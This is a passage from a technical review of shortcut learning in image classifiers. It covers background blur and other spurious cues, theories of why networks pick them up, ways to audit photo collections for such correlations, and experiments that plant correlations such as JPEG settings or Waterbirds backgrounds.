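A similar experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset that artificially pairs birds with land or water backgrounds. The best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image.

The proposed explanation is that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest images. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, a model that relied on blur would have to memorise the 100 exceptions. If a shape rule would get 200 of the 1,000 wrong because the animals are small or partly hidden, training would favour blur. It would favour shape if that rule got only 50 wrong.

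Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with many extra random inputs, which the model can use to memorise individual photographs. Each memorised photograph needs weight on its own random inputs, so the squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the spurious cue, but with the total number of photographs if it uses a noisy true cue. Maximum-margin training ends at the smallest weights that fit the training photographs, so it ends at the spurious cue when exceptions are rare enough. They proved that the worst-group error is then at least two thirds.

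The theorem requires severe conditions: at least 2,000 photographs that follow the correlation for each one that breaks it, a spurious cue with hardly any noise, and a true cue with a lot of noise. In simulations, a 9:1 ratio was enough to produce the effect, as long as the spurious cue was also more informative than the true one. When the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious cue with noise, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Larger models also had lower worst-group error on the portraits when the researchers discarded images until all groups were the same size. A large network's error on its worst group fell to 15.1%, although it trained on only 3.4% of the data. This supports the account, because discarding images leaves less for the true cue to explain.

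A network with enough capacity can memorise the training images where blur predicts the wrong class, and so keep using blur for the rest. Without that capacity, it would have to reduce its errors on those images some other way.

### Simple cues

The reasons above apply even if blur is no easier to detect than an animal. If blur is easier to detect, simplicity bias is another reason to expect a shortcut. This is the tendency of training to produce simple decision rules even when more complicated ones would also fit the data. It helps explain why huge networks work on new data at all, but it can also keep them from learning a better cue.

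In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the categories. The simplest cues need only one threshold, with one label above it and the other below. In a more complex cue, the labels alternate in bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds.

When both kinds of cue predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Randomising all the complex cues left their accuracy unchanged, while randomising the simple cue reduced it to chance. The networks did learn the complex cues once the simple one was removed.

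The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In one dataset, the simple cue was 95% reliable and the complex cues, with seven bands each, were 100% reliable. Networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% accuracy on new data, but those trained with the simple cue as well reached only about 95% because they relied on it entirely. This is relevant to blur because blur never predicts the animal perfectly.

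An experiment with images gave a similar result. Each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks classified the pictures perfectly using the digit alone, and swapping the vehicles did not change their answers. One of those networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

The theorem that accompanies these experiments covers a network with one hidden layer trained for a small, fixed number of steps, with the simple and complex cues in separate inputs. It does not cover much longer training. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide such a definition, but only for networks with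 one hidden layer.

Detecting blur takes much less processing than recognising a fox in any pose, although blur is not a simple cue in the raw pixels by the definition of Shah and colleagues. A weighted sum of pixel values cannot measure sharpness, because an edge from dark to light cancels one from light to dark. A network has to respond to both kinds of edge and add up the responses, which takes one nonlinear layer, and it can then detect blur with a single threshold.

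### How reliable a cue is and how easy it is to extract

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that are often merged when a cue is called "strong". Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the two-cue model, the 90% is blur's predictivity and the 3 relates to its availability.

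Researchers generated data with a true cue that was right 90% of the time, and varied how predictive a second cue was and how available it was, meaning how easily a network could extract it. They measured excess reliance on the second cue by subtracting a statistically optimal classifier's reliance from the trained network's, since even the optimal classifier should use a second cue that adds information. Networks relied too heavily on the more available cue, even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks did so more than shallow ones, and linear models hardly did so at all.

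In one image test, the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when the other was more reliable. The researchers suggest this may explain why networks use backgrounds at the expense of objects, which are usually smaller. In tests with bird pictures, networks recognised birds on misleading backgrounds better after the researchers covered parts of the background or removed its colour. Changing the background's fine detail also affected how much the networks relied on it. This last result is the closest to blur, although the cue was the type of landscape rather than its sharpness.

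They also proved that availability doesn't bias a linear network, but does bias a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) towards the more available of two equally predictive cues. The proof applies to extremely wide two-layer networks, assumes very little variation within each category and approximates the network's exact formula. It establishes the direction of the bias but doesn't suggest a large effect, because the difference first appears in a ninth derivative.

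*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about linear networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes very wide networks in which training fits a fixed set of patterns, each at its own speed. After time t, the fraction of a pattern's original error that remains is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, training removes 99% of its error in the time it takes to remove 37% of the other's. In this model, patterns shared by many training images have larger eigenvalues, so training picks up the shortcut first.

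The shortcut also keeps more influence at the end. When the average images of the groups point in unrelated directions, the weight on group k's direction is

w_k = π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the group's share of the data, m_k is the length of its average image and v is the average variance within the groups. With m = 1 and v = 1, a group with 45% of the photographs gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. Without variance, both get 1. Real photographs vary a great deal within each group, so Lim and colleagues consider the assumption of little variation risky.

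The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the statistical optimum, while the formula of Lim and colleagues describes the optimal linear fit. When the true cue is noisy, the best possible rule for the training distribution also uses the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for linear regression, in which some reliance on a spurious cue can reduce the error on test data from the same source as the training data. In such cases the training objective is at fault, and a better optimiser would not fix the problem.

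Lim and colleagues checked their account on ResNet-18 with the bird and portrait datasets, where the shortcut labels did match the fast patterns more closely. But they had picked those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes the agreement less surprising.

### Blur as missing detail

By these standards, blur should be highly available. A blur circle 17 pixels wide, as in the telephoto example, reduces any pattern with a wavelength under 14 pixels to at most about 13% of its original strength. This loss is detectable within a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, the size that Landecker's HMAX used in its first layer, and the background contains thousands of such patches. The blur-sensitive units that Entezari and Bair found in the second layer of AlexNet are consistent with blur being highly available. But this is still an inference, because availability also depends on how easy the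 animal is to recognise.

Image classifiers can learn fine detail early in training, even though networks that learn to reproduce a curve fit its slow variations first and its fine detail later. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues generated small images in four categories, one of which contained waves from only a single band of the spectrum. ResNet-18 learned that category first whichever band it was, including the finest. The order of learning depended on how clearly each category's spectrum differed from the others.

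They found similar effects in ten categories from ImageNet. Zebra pictures have unusually strong medium and fine detail, hummingbird pictures have unusually weak detail at almost every scale, and the network learned both categories early. Blur mainly removes fine detail, but the hummingbird pictures were weak in coarse detail too, which suggests that plain or low-contrast backgrounds contributed as well as blurred ones.

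A network can learn a category early without using a shortcut for it, so Wang and colleagues also tested for shortcuts. For each category, they filtered all the test images to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that category. They then looked for categories that the network still recognised but also assigned to many images of other things.

| Category, ResNet-18 | Still recognised with 5% of frequencies | Other images given this label |
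|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| Hummingbird | 40% | 2% |

Researchers identified frequency shortcuts for zebras and container ships. The evidence is weak for hummingbirds, the most blur-like of the three classes, because hardly any other images were labelled as hummingbirds. A larger network, ResNet-50, relied less on the zebra frequencies but learned a shortcut for airliners, so greater capacity changed the shortcuts but did not eliminate them.

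### Whether longer training removes the shortcut

In the two-cue model, training eventually moves away from blur. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a general law for when networks do this. It depends on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If the shortcut solution has larger weights than the solution based on real features, they argue, weight decay gradually pulls the network from the first to the second. The delay is proportional to

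(1/(ηλ)) × ln(V_sc/V_st)

where η is the step size, λ is now the strength of the weight decay, and V_sc and V_st are the squared sizes of the weights in the shortcut solution and the feature-based one. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a tenfold difference in size, this comes to about 23,000 steps. The theory predicts that networks keep the shortcut under weak decay, abandon it after a delay under moderate decay and fail to learn under strong decay.

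The experiments support this only in part. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images, matching the colour to the category 95% of the time, and tested the networks on images without borders. A small network reached 58–69% accuracy under weak decay, 55–58% under moderate decay and 26–44% under strong decay. It therefore did best under weak decay, where the theory predicts that the shortcut should persist. ResNet-18 did best under moderate decay, at 78%, as predicted. The delay did not follow the formula. On the bird pictures, worst-group accuracy stayed at about 8% regardless of the decay. Truong and Truong attribute these failures to datasets in which the two solutions do not differ clearly in weight size.

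The derivation also has a gap, because it shows that the weights shrink but not that the network starts to use the animal. It assumes that the training error no longer affects the weights, so only decay and random noise change them. Decay alone multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves every predicted label unchanged in a ReLU network without constant terms.

The main dispute is over which solution has the smaller weights. Truong and Truong define the shortcut as the solution with the larger weights, but their argument that training reaches it first requires it to have the smaller weights. In Sagawa and colleagues' theorem, the shortcut with memorised exceptions has the smaller weights, so weight decay would favour it. In the two-cue model, shape alone needs the smallest weights when every animal is easy to see, but a mixture of shape and blur needs smaller weights when even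 a few foxes are half-hidden.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers another theory, which treats the two cues as competitors. It assumes one true cue and one shortcut, each with its own part of the network. That assumption is hard to apply to blur, because blur-sensitive units like AlexNet's could serve both cues at once.

Whether longer training or stronger weight decay would help against blur therefore depends on how many photographs break the correlation, how much the blur varies, and how hard the animals are to recognise when the background is sharp.

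## Measuring whether photo collections tie blur and camera settings to categories

Anyone can count the photographs that break a correlation before training a model. For background blur, this means counting the photographs with blurred backgrounds within a category and among the rest. Landecker's dissertation gives neither count. One person could sort AnimalDB's 1,200 pictures by eye in a day. ImageNet-1k, the standard subset of ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, so a full audit of it needs a program to measure blur.

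### One sharpness score per picture

The variance of the Laplacian is a widely used measure of blur. For each pixel, a program adds up the brightness of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own brightness. The result is 0 where brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate, and far from 0 at an abrupt edge. *Learning to Autofocus* (2020) defines the score as the variance of these results over the whole image.

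Suppose the brightness jumps from 100 to 200 between two neighbouring columns of pixels. The Laplacian is 100 on one side of the edge and −100 on the other, so each row contributes 100² + 100² = 20,000 to the sum of squares. If blur spreads the same edge over ten steps of 10, the Laplacian is nonzero only at the two ends of the ramp, where it is 10 and −10, so each row contributes 10² + 10² = 200, a hundredth as much.

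This works well for autofocus, where a camera compares several pictures of one scene. An audit compares different scenes, so a low variance can mean either that a picture is blurred or that the scene has little detail. Zhang and Yan point out in *Rethinking the Defocus Blur Detection Problem and A Real-Time Deep DBD Model* that sky and ground have weak brightness changes whether or not they are in focus. *GBSD* (2023), which describes a way to generate pictures with background blur, treats low variance as a sign of that blur. This is reasonable when comparing versions of one picture but unreliable across a whole collection.

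The score also combines detail from the subject and the background. Suppose a fox covers 20% of a picture, its fur has a Laplacian variance of 1,000, and the blurred background has almost none. The picture scores about 200. In a landscape that is sharp throughout, grass with a variance of 600 covers 30% and clear sky with almost none covers the rest, so the landscape scores about 180 and is rated blurrier than the fox picture.

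### A map of blur by region

A defocus map gives the estimated blur in each part of a picture. To make one, the program that Park, Tai and colleagues describe in *A Unified Approach of Multi-scale Deep and Hand-crafted Features for Defocus Estimation* finds the picture's edges and cuts out patches around points on them, small where the edge is strong and larger where it is weak. A neural network sorts each patch into one of 11 levels of blur. After filtering out stray values, the program spreads the estimates from the edges into the smooth areas between them, using the picture's colours as a guide.

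The network chose the right blur level for 94% of test patches, compared with 9% for guessing. *Single image deep defocus estimation and its applications* (2021) uses 20 levels and patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Both methods model defocus as Gaussian blur, a standard mathematical smoothing that only approximates lens blur.

The map only partly solves the problem of smooth sky. Sharp and blurred sky look alike in any patch, so the map takes its values there from neighbouring edges. These are usually right for sky above a mountain ridge, because both are far away, but may be wrong for sky behind a nearby fox's ear.

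A network that detects blur can also learn a shortcut. If most of its training pictures show a sharp subject against a soft background, it can do well by labeling every subject it finds as sharp. Zhang and Yan warn that what a region depicts can mislead blur detection, and they name two hard cases, a prominent subject that is out of focus and a background that is in focus. They swapped 64 × 64 pixel patches within training pictures, since a sharp patch stays sharp wherever it lands, and gave the hard regions more weight. An audit has to count animals in front of sharp backgrounds, because they are exceptions to the correlation. If the detector misses them, the correlation will seem stronger than it is, so someone should check a sample by eye.

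### From counts to Cramér's V

Once every photograph has a label for blur, Cramér's V measures how strongly blur and category go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. It compares the observed counts with those expected if the two were unrelated. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, half show an animal and half have a blurred background, so the expected count is 250 in every cell:

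| | Blurred background | Sharp background |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 450 (expected 250) | 50 (expected 250) |
| No animal | 50 (expected 250) | 450 (expected 250) |

The formulas are

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E and V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

where O is the observed count in a cell, E is the expected count, n is the number of photographs, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Each cell contributes 200²/250 = 160, so χ² is 640 and V = √(640/1,000) = 0.8. For the hypothetical AnimalDB split of 70% blurred against 14%, V would be about 0.57.

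With many categories, the same V can describe very different patterns. Suppose half of all images in a collection of 1,000 equally large categories have a yes/no cue. A V of 0.047 could mean that the cue appears in about 48% or 52% of the images in every category. It could also mean that the cue appears in every image of one category, no images of another, and about half the images of each remaining category. An auditor therefore needs the cue's share in each category as well as V.

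Some software automates part of this. The program described in Cleanlab's *Datalab Issue Types* checks how much better it can predict the labels from one image property, such as blurriness, than by always guessing the most common category. The company's developers also ran a related program, CleanVision, on the 30,607 images in Caltech-256 and found that every picture in the "car-side" category is grayscale. But a program that reduces blur to a single value per image cannot show whether the blur is in the background or the subject.

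### Settings and categories in ImageNet and Re-LAION

Stojnić and colleagues calculated V for ImageNet using compression settings instead of blur. They combined the quality level of each JPEG file with its chroma subsampling, which determines how much colour detail the file keeps. The association with the labels was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, the full collection of about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

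Both values are low, and the researchers call them hard to interpret. Images that they deliberately recompressed offer one comparison. When a tenth of the images got a setting reserved for their category and the rest got a random one, V was about 0.1. The natural association in ImageNet-1k is about half as strong.

Chance may account for part of the measured association. Even when labels and settings are unrelated, V averages about √((K − 1)/n), where K is the number of categories and n is the number of photos, provided there are fewer settings than categories. That is about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. If the published values are not corrected for this, the real association is weaker than reported, but it is still present and still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

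Compression reveals little about the lens, so Stojnić and colleagues turned to acquisition metadata, the details of how a photo was taken that cameras store in the file as Exif tags. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of web images with captions, still have these tags. A program sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Besides the difference in focal length between football and plots of land, the researchers found that aperture differs between weddings and eyewear, and exposure time between birds and kitchens.

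They picked these pairs because the contrasts were clear, so the pairs don't show what is typical. In a random sample of 6.4 million of the images, V was 0.255 between topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity (ISO). The calculation left out focal length, which matters most for background blur. Only about 2% of the images in the collection have Exif tags, and the photographers and websites that preserve the tags may differ from the rest.

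An auditor who uses such tags has to decide how finely to group their values. In YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million pictures and videos from Flickr, *EXIF as Language* (2023) counts 137 aperture values and 2,062 exposure times. Keeping every value separate would leave few images in most cells, and V would rise by chance.

Researchers have long known that camera settings carry information about the scene. Boutell and Luo (2004) found that exposure time, flash and subject distance were the most useful tags for telling indoor from outdoor pictures and for detecting sunsets. These associations have an obvious cause, since indoor scenes are usually darker than outdoor ones. In *MirBot* (2017), phone metadata alone predicted broad categories of objects surprisingly well, but the metadata included the phone's location, so the result does not show how much the camera settings contributed.

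### Why aperture does not determine blur

The aperture a camera records can't substitute for measuring blur, because by the blur-circle formula, blur also depends on focal length and the distances to the subject and background. With a 50 mm lens at f/2.8 on a 36 mm sensor, a subject at 1 m and a background at 10 m give a blur circle of about 0.85 mm, or 6 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. With the same lens and setting, a subject at 20 m and a background at 50 m give about 0.03 mm, or a fifth of a pixel, though the Exif tags for aperture and focal length would be identical.

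A camera may record the distance to the subject, but not normally the distance to the background. On phones, no aperture tag reflects the blur that portrait mode adds.

*Fine-grained Defocus Blur Control for Generative Image Models* (2025) illustrates why aperture alone is not enough to identify photographs with a shallow depth of field. To collect such photographs for training, the researchers kept only those with f-numbers below 10, removed smartphone pictures because of their artificial blur, and ran a classifier that distinguishes no blur, desirable blur and undesirable blur. They were building an image generator and did not compare categories, but an audit could use the same three filters.

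No one appears to have counted how often backgrounds are blurred in each category of ImageNet, Re-LAION or any other large collection. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who described the Corel library and measured its amplitude spectrum but did not count blurred backgrounds.

A rough survey of background blur would not take much work. Checking 100 randomly chosen photographs per category would give an estimated share of blurred backgrounds within about 10 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. For ImageNet-1k, that means 100,000 photographs, or about 140 hours of work at five seconds each.

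### Collections with a recognisable style

Photographic habits leave measurable differences between whole collections. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to name the source of an image, choosing from 12 collections that included Corel and ImageNet. The best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When the researchers cropped images from five of the collections to show only cars, a classifier still named the source correctly 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

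They distinguish several causes. Selection bias means that a collection favours certain kinds of image, such as street scenes. Capture bias means that photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways, and background blur is a natural example. Negative set bias means that the photographs without the object may poorly represent the rest of the world. Negative set bias matters for AnimalDB as much as the animal portraits do, because blur would have been a much weaker cue if the pictures without animals had included portraits of people and close-ups of flowers.

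Much larger and more varied collections have not removed these styles. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to tell which of three collections an image came from, using a million images from each. The collections were YFCC (the Flickr pictures) and two from the wider web, CC and DataComp. The network identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and an average of 45.4% for 20 volunteers. As a control, the researchers drew three sets from a single collection, and networks could not tell new images from these sets apart.

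Blurring all the images heavily before training reduced accuracy only to 78.1%, so a network can tell the collections apart without differences in fine sharpness. The network trained on the original images may still have used those differences, because a network that loses one cue can learn another.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out which differences are informative. They removed everything but one kind of information from the images and trained a new network each time:

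| What the network received | Source named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distances | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

These percentages overlap, since outlines give some information about content and fine detail includes outlines. They show that the collections differ in many kinds of information, but not how much each kind contributes to the 82%.

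Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the signal to a more trivial cause, the traces left when images of different original sizes are all resized to 224 × 224 pixels. They generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and their three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the researchers grouped real images by content, without using the collection labels, the groups matched the collections for only 47% of images.

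The textures are good evidence that networks use traces of resizing. The 47% is weaker evidence that the collections hardly differ in content, because a program that sorts images into three groups will group them by the largest differences in content, which may not be the differences between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same content measurements reached 67%, and Zeng and colleagues got 64% from written descriptions, which contain no pixels.

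Resizing is also a problem for blur audits. A small image enlarged to 224 pixels has little fine detail anywhere, so it will get a low sharpness score and be classed as blurred even if everything was in focus when the photo was taken. An auditor should record each image's original size along with its sharpness score.

If a developer takes the animals from one photo collection and the landscapes from another, every difference in style between the collections becomes a spurious correlation. A recognisable style alone doesn't create a shortcut, because it doesn't distinguish the categories within a collection. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) examined a dataset with a similar fault, in which certain cameras were tied to certain labels, and networks used this link. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling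 and transforms* (2025) describes work in which classifiers did better than chance using only small, seemingly blank patches of background, where traces of how a picture was taken can survive.

### The size and position of objects

Framing is easier to measure than blur, because ImageNet has boxes drawn around many of its objects. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) used these boxes to calculate two scores for each category. The size score is the average share of the image that the box covers. The centre score is 1 minus the average distance between the middle of the box and the middle of the image. In most categories the objects are close to the centre, and on average they fill about half the picture. "Toyshop" scores highest on both, "balance beam" has the lowest size score, and "volleyball" has the lowest centre score.

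Size affects blur through the magnification in the blur-circle formula, but a high size score does not imply a blurred background. A bird 20 cm long and a shop front 10 m wide can both span half the sensor. The magnification is 50 times greater for the bird, and the blur circle is also 50 times larger if the lens opening is the same and the background is very distant.

Fatima and colleagues also removed the objects from the images and filled the gaps. A network could still recognise the category somewhat more often when its objects were typically small and off-centre, though the correlation was weak. They then pasted objects at different sizes into the centre of other backgrounds. For ResNet-50, replacing an object's own background with a random one lowered accuracy from 66% to 47% when the object filled a quarter of the picture, and from 39% to 9% when it filled a sixteenth. Moving the object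 to a corner made much less difference. An auditor who finds that blur correlates with category should therefore also check object size, since a network may depend more on the background when the object is small.

### From a correlation to a shortcut

An audit can rule out some explanations. If blurred backgrounds are equally common in two categories of the same size, a classifier with 90% accuracy must be using something besides blur. But a strong association between blur and category doesn't show that a classifier relies on blur. In the 1,000 photographs, V is 0.8 whether the classifier relies on blur or recognises the fox, because V is calculated without the classifier. The source tags in the horse pictures are a real example, since only one of the two classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested relied on them.

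## Training experiments with a planted correlation

Comparing existing datasets can't show whether a correlation makes a classifier rely on a cue, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. Stojnić and colleagues compared networks of four designs trained on ImageNet-1k and on ImageNet-21k, where the link between compression settings and categories is stronger. The ImageNet-21k networks carried more information about compression, and that information interfered more with their recognition of content. But ImageNet-21k also has about ten times as many images and 22 times as many categories, and the training recipes differed slightly.

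Planting a correlation in the training images can show whether it causes a network's behavior, which case reports, audits and attribution maps cannot do. Experimenters add a cue to the images that correlates with a category at a known strength, train a network, and test it on images where the cue is missing or accompanies the wrong category. They then repeat the training on the same photographs with a weaker correlation or none. If the networks' behavior differs by more than it usually does between repeated training runs, the correlation caused the difference.

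*Feature salience* (2026) describes an example with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The researchers put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They also made a version with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal, and another with no watermarks. The half-and-half version is the better control because it has as many watermarks as the 80:20 version and differs only in how they are linked to the label. A network trained without watermarks may fail on a watermarked picture simply because the watermark is unfamiliar.

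*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a network may not use a planted cue, even one that always matches the label, because it can reach high accuracy with the evidence already in the pictures. To guarantee that the network uses the cue, the researchers reassign labels so that the original content predicts them less well. This provides the known shortcut needed to test explanation methods, but it can't show whether the network would have learned that shortcut from correctly labelled pictures.

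### Compression settings in ImageNet

Stojnić and colleagues planted a cue that people can hardly see. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two levels of colour detail to get 22 compression settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with probability p and otherwise one of the 22 at random. Cramér's V between setting and category is roughly p.

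Even at 100%, the compression setting only narrows the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45. A classifier that used nothing else would be right at most 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the setting does help when several categories fit the image's content.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 at each of seven values of p, from 0 to 100%, and examined it with tests from Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. These tests use the network's features, the numbers it calculates for an image before the final decision. To measure recognition, a program labels each test image according to the reference images with the most similar features. To measure how much the features reveal about an image's history, a linear classifier tries to work out from them how someone compressed or resized the image, or which camera took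 it. A ResNet-50 trained on unmodified ImageNet gives these values for comparison:

| Property to predict | Possible answers | Guessing, if all are equally common | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 17% | 37.3% |
| Resizing | 3 | 33% | 63.4% |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11% | 23.8% |
| Aperture | 17 | 6% | 11.9% |

The researchers also test whether compression interferes with recognition. They first recompress the reference images so that those in the correct category have the same compression setting as the test image and all others have a different one. Then they do the reverse. If compression had no effect, accuracy would be the same both times. For the network trained on unmodified ImageNet, it differs by 2.7 percentage points.

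Accuracy on the original ImageNet test images was about the same with weak planted correlations as with none, but it fell significantly as the correlation became strong. Accuracy rose instead on test images that the researchers had recompressed in the same way as the training images. A developer who relied on recompressed test images would have seen accuracy rise while the network got worse at recognising ordinary images. Compression also interfered more with recognition as the correlation became stronger.

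At p = 0, the linear classifier predicted compression only about as well as chance, and less well than it did for the network trained on unmodified ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that ImageNet contains a natural correlation, but random recompression could by itself have taught the network to ignore compression, because the network was trained on every category at all 22 settings. The comparison among the seven planted strengths avoids this problem because the overall mix of settings is about the same in each.

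As p increased, the linear classifier also got better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture from the features, though the researchers had planted none of these. They conclude that the network had learned to use faint pixel-level traces in general. Recognition of content got worse as prediction of aperture got better, so the classifier probably wasn't inferring aperture from the scene, even though photographers open the lens wider in the dark. For blur, this means that a network could become sensitive to how a photograph was taken because of a correlation that has nothing to do with the lens.

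Two vision transformers, a newer type of network, gave similar results. So did an experiment that planted a correlation with image size instead of compression, using 13 sizes from a quarter to four times the original area. In another experiment, all the images in some categories had a fixed setting, and those in the other categories had random ones. This seemed to affect the network more than a partial link in every category. Part of the difference may be because a complete link in half the categories gives V = √0.5 ≈ 0.71, while a 50% link in every category gives V = 0.5.

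Stojnić and colleagues then examined the five blocks of layers in a ResNet-50. In every network, the features already contained a lot of information about compression after the second block, and more after the third. In the deeper blocks, this information faded in the network trained on unmodified ImageNet but kept growing, along with information about resizing, in the network trained with a strong planted correlation. Blur-sensitive units in an early layer, like those Entezari and Bair found in AlexNet, are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Blur information that persists into the last layers would be better evidence, though features can contain information that does not affect the predicted label.

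The researchers also plotted the features of images from two categories, with each image compressed in two ways. For the network trained on unmodified ImageNet, the points grouped by category. For the network trained at p = 100%, they grouped by compression, and the two categories were almost completely mixed.

### Camera settings in web photographs

Aperture can't be changed after a photograph is taken, so for camera settings Stojnić and colleagues selected images instead of altering them. They used three sets of 6.4 million photographs from Re-LAION-2B. One was the random sample described earlier, where V between caption topic and the combination of camera settings was 0.255. To strengthen the link, they kept only images from the 40 most frequent topics for each combination, which raised V to 0.396. To weaken it, they reduced every topic within a combination to the number of images in that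 combination's rarest topic, which lowered V to 0.166.

They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set using the method behind CLIP, a model that links images and text. The method trains an image network and a text network together to produce similar features for a photograph and its own caption, and different features for mismatched pairs. It uses captions instead of category labels.

In the test, a program takes a photograph, such as one from a smartphone, and searches for a picture with matching content from a different type of camera. The other pictures in the search come either from the same type of camera as the starting photograph or from a different type. The camera type consistently interfered more with the search after training on the strengthened set, and tended to interfere less after training on the weakened set. Recognition of ImageNet categories was best after training on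 the weakened set and worst after the strengthened one. Two other network designs gave consistent results.

A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting compression or camera properties from the features did not clearly follow the strength of the correlation. Stojnić and colleagues consider interference with recognition the more important sign, which is reasonable because a network can encode camera settings without using them. But in the compression experiment both measures increased together, so the support here is weaker.

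The three sets also contain different photographs, so the selection may have changed more than the correlation. The researchers checked that topics common in the random sample were generally common in the other two sets, but the pictures within a topic could still differ. The experiment adds evidence about correlations of natural strength, since a network trained on the weakened set did better than one trained on the random sample. It provides little evidence about background blur, because the combinations of settings left out focal length.

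### Birds on land and water

The Waterbirds dataset contains the best-known planted correlation in image classification. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with a collection of bird photographs that included a precise outline of each bird, cut out the birds, and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests) from a collection of scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all others as landbirds.

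In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Of its 4,795 images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on each background, so the rare groups are large enough to measure accuracy on them. To calculate average accuracy, the researchers weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which makes the average comparable to accuracy on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data.

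They used a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet. The first row of the table is a hypothetical classifier that looks only at the background:

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Water means waterbird" | 95% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 after 1 pass through the training set | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50 after 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50 with strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% |

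After one pass, the network classified images almost exactly as the background rule would, which matches the early steps of the two-cue model. After 300 passes, it classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60% of the new images in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was much lower with strong weight decay than with standard training, although that run also used a lower learning rate.

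The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the background matters. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training images, their errors contribute only about half a percentage point to the average error of 2.7%. Even if all the other errors were on waterbirds on water, about 22% of the images, the network would still get 90% of those right. Putting a waterbird on land instead of water would therefore lower accuracy by at least 30 percentage points.

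This comparison shows that the network relies on the background. Showing that the 95% correlation caused this reliance would also require training the same network on birds pasted onto backgrounds without the correlation. Later experiments come close to this. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for standard training on Waterbirds and 85.8% after rebalancing the training data using the true group labels.

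### Dogs in generated landscapes

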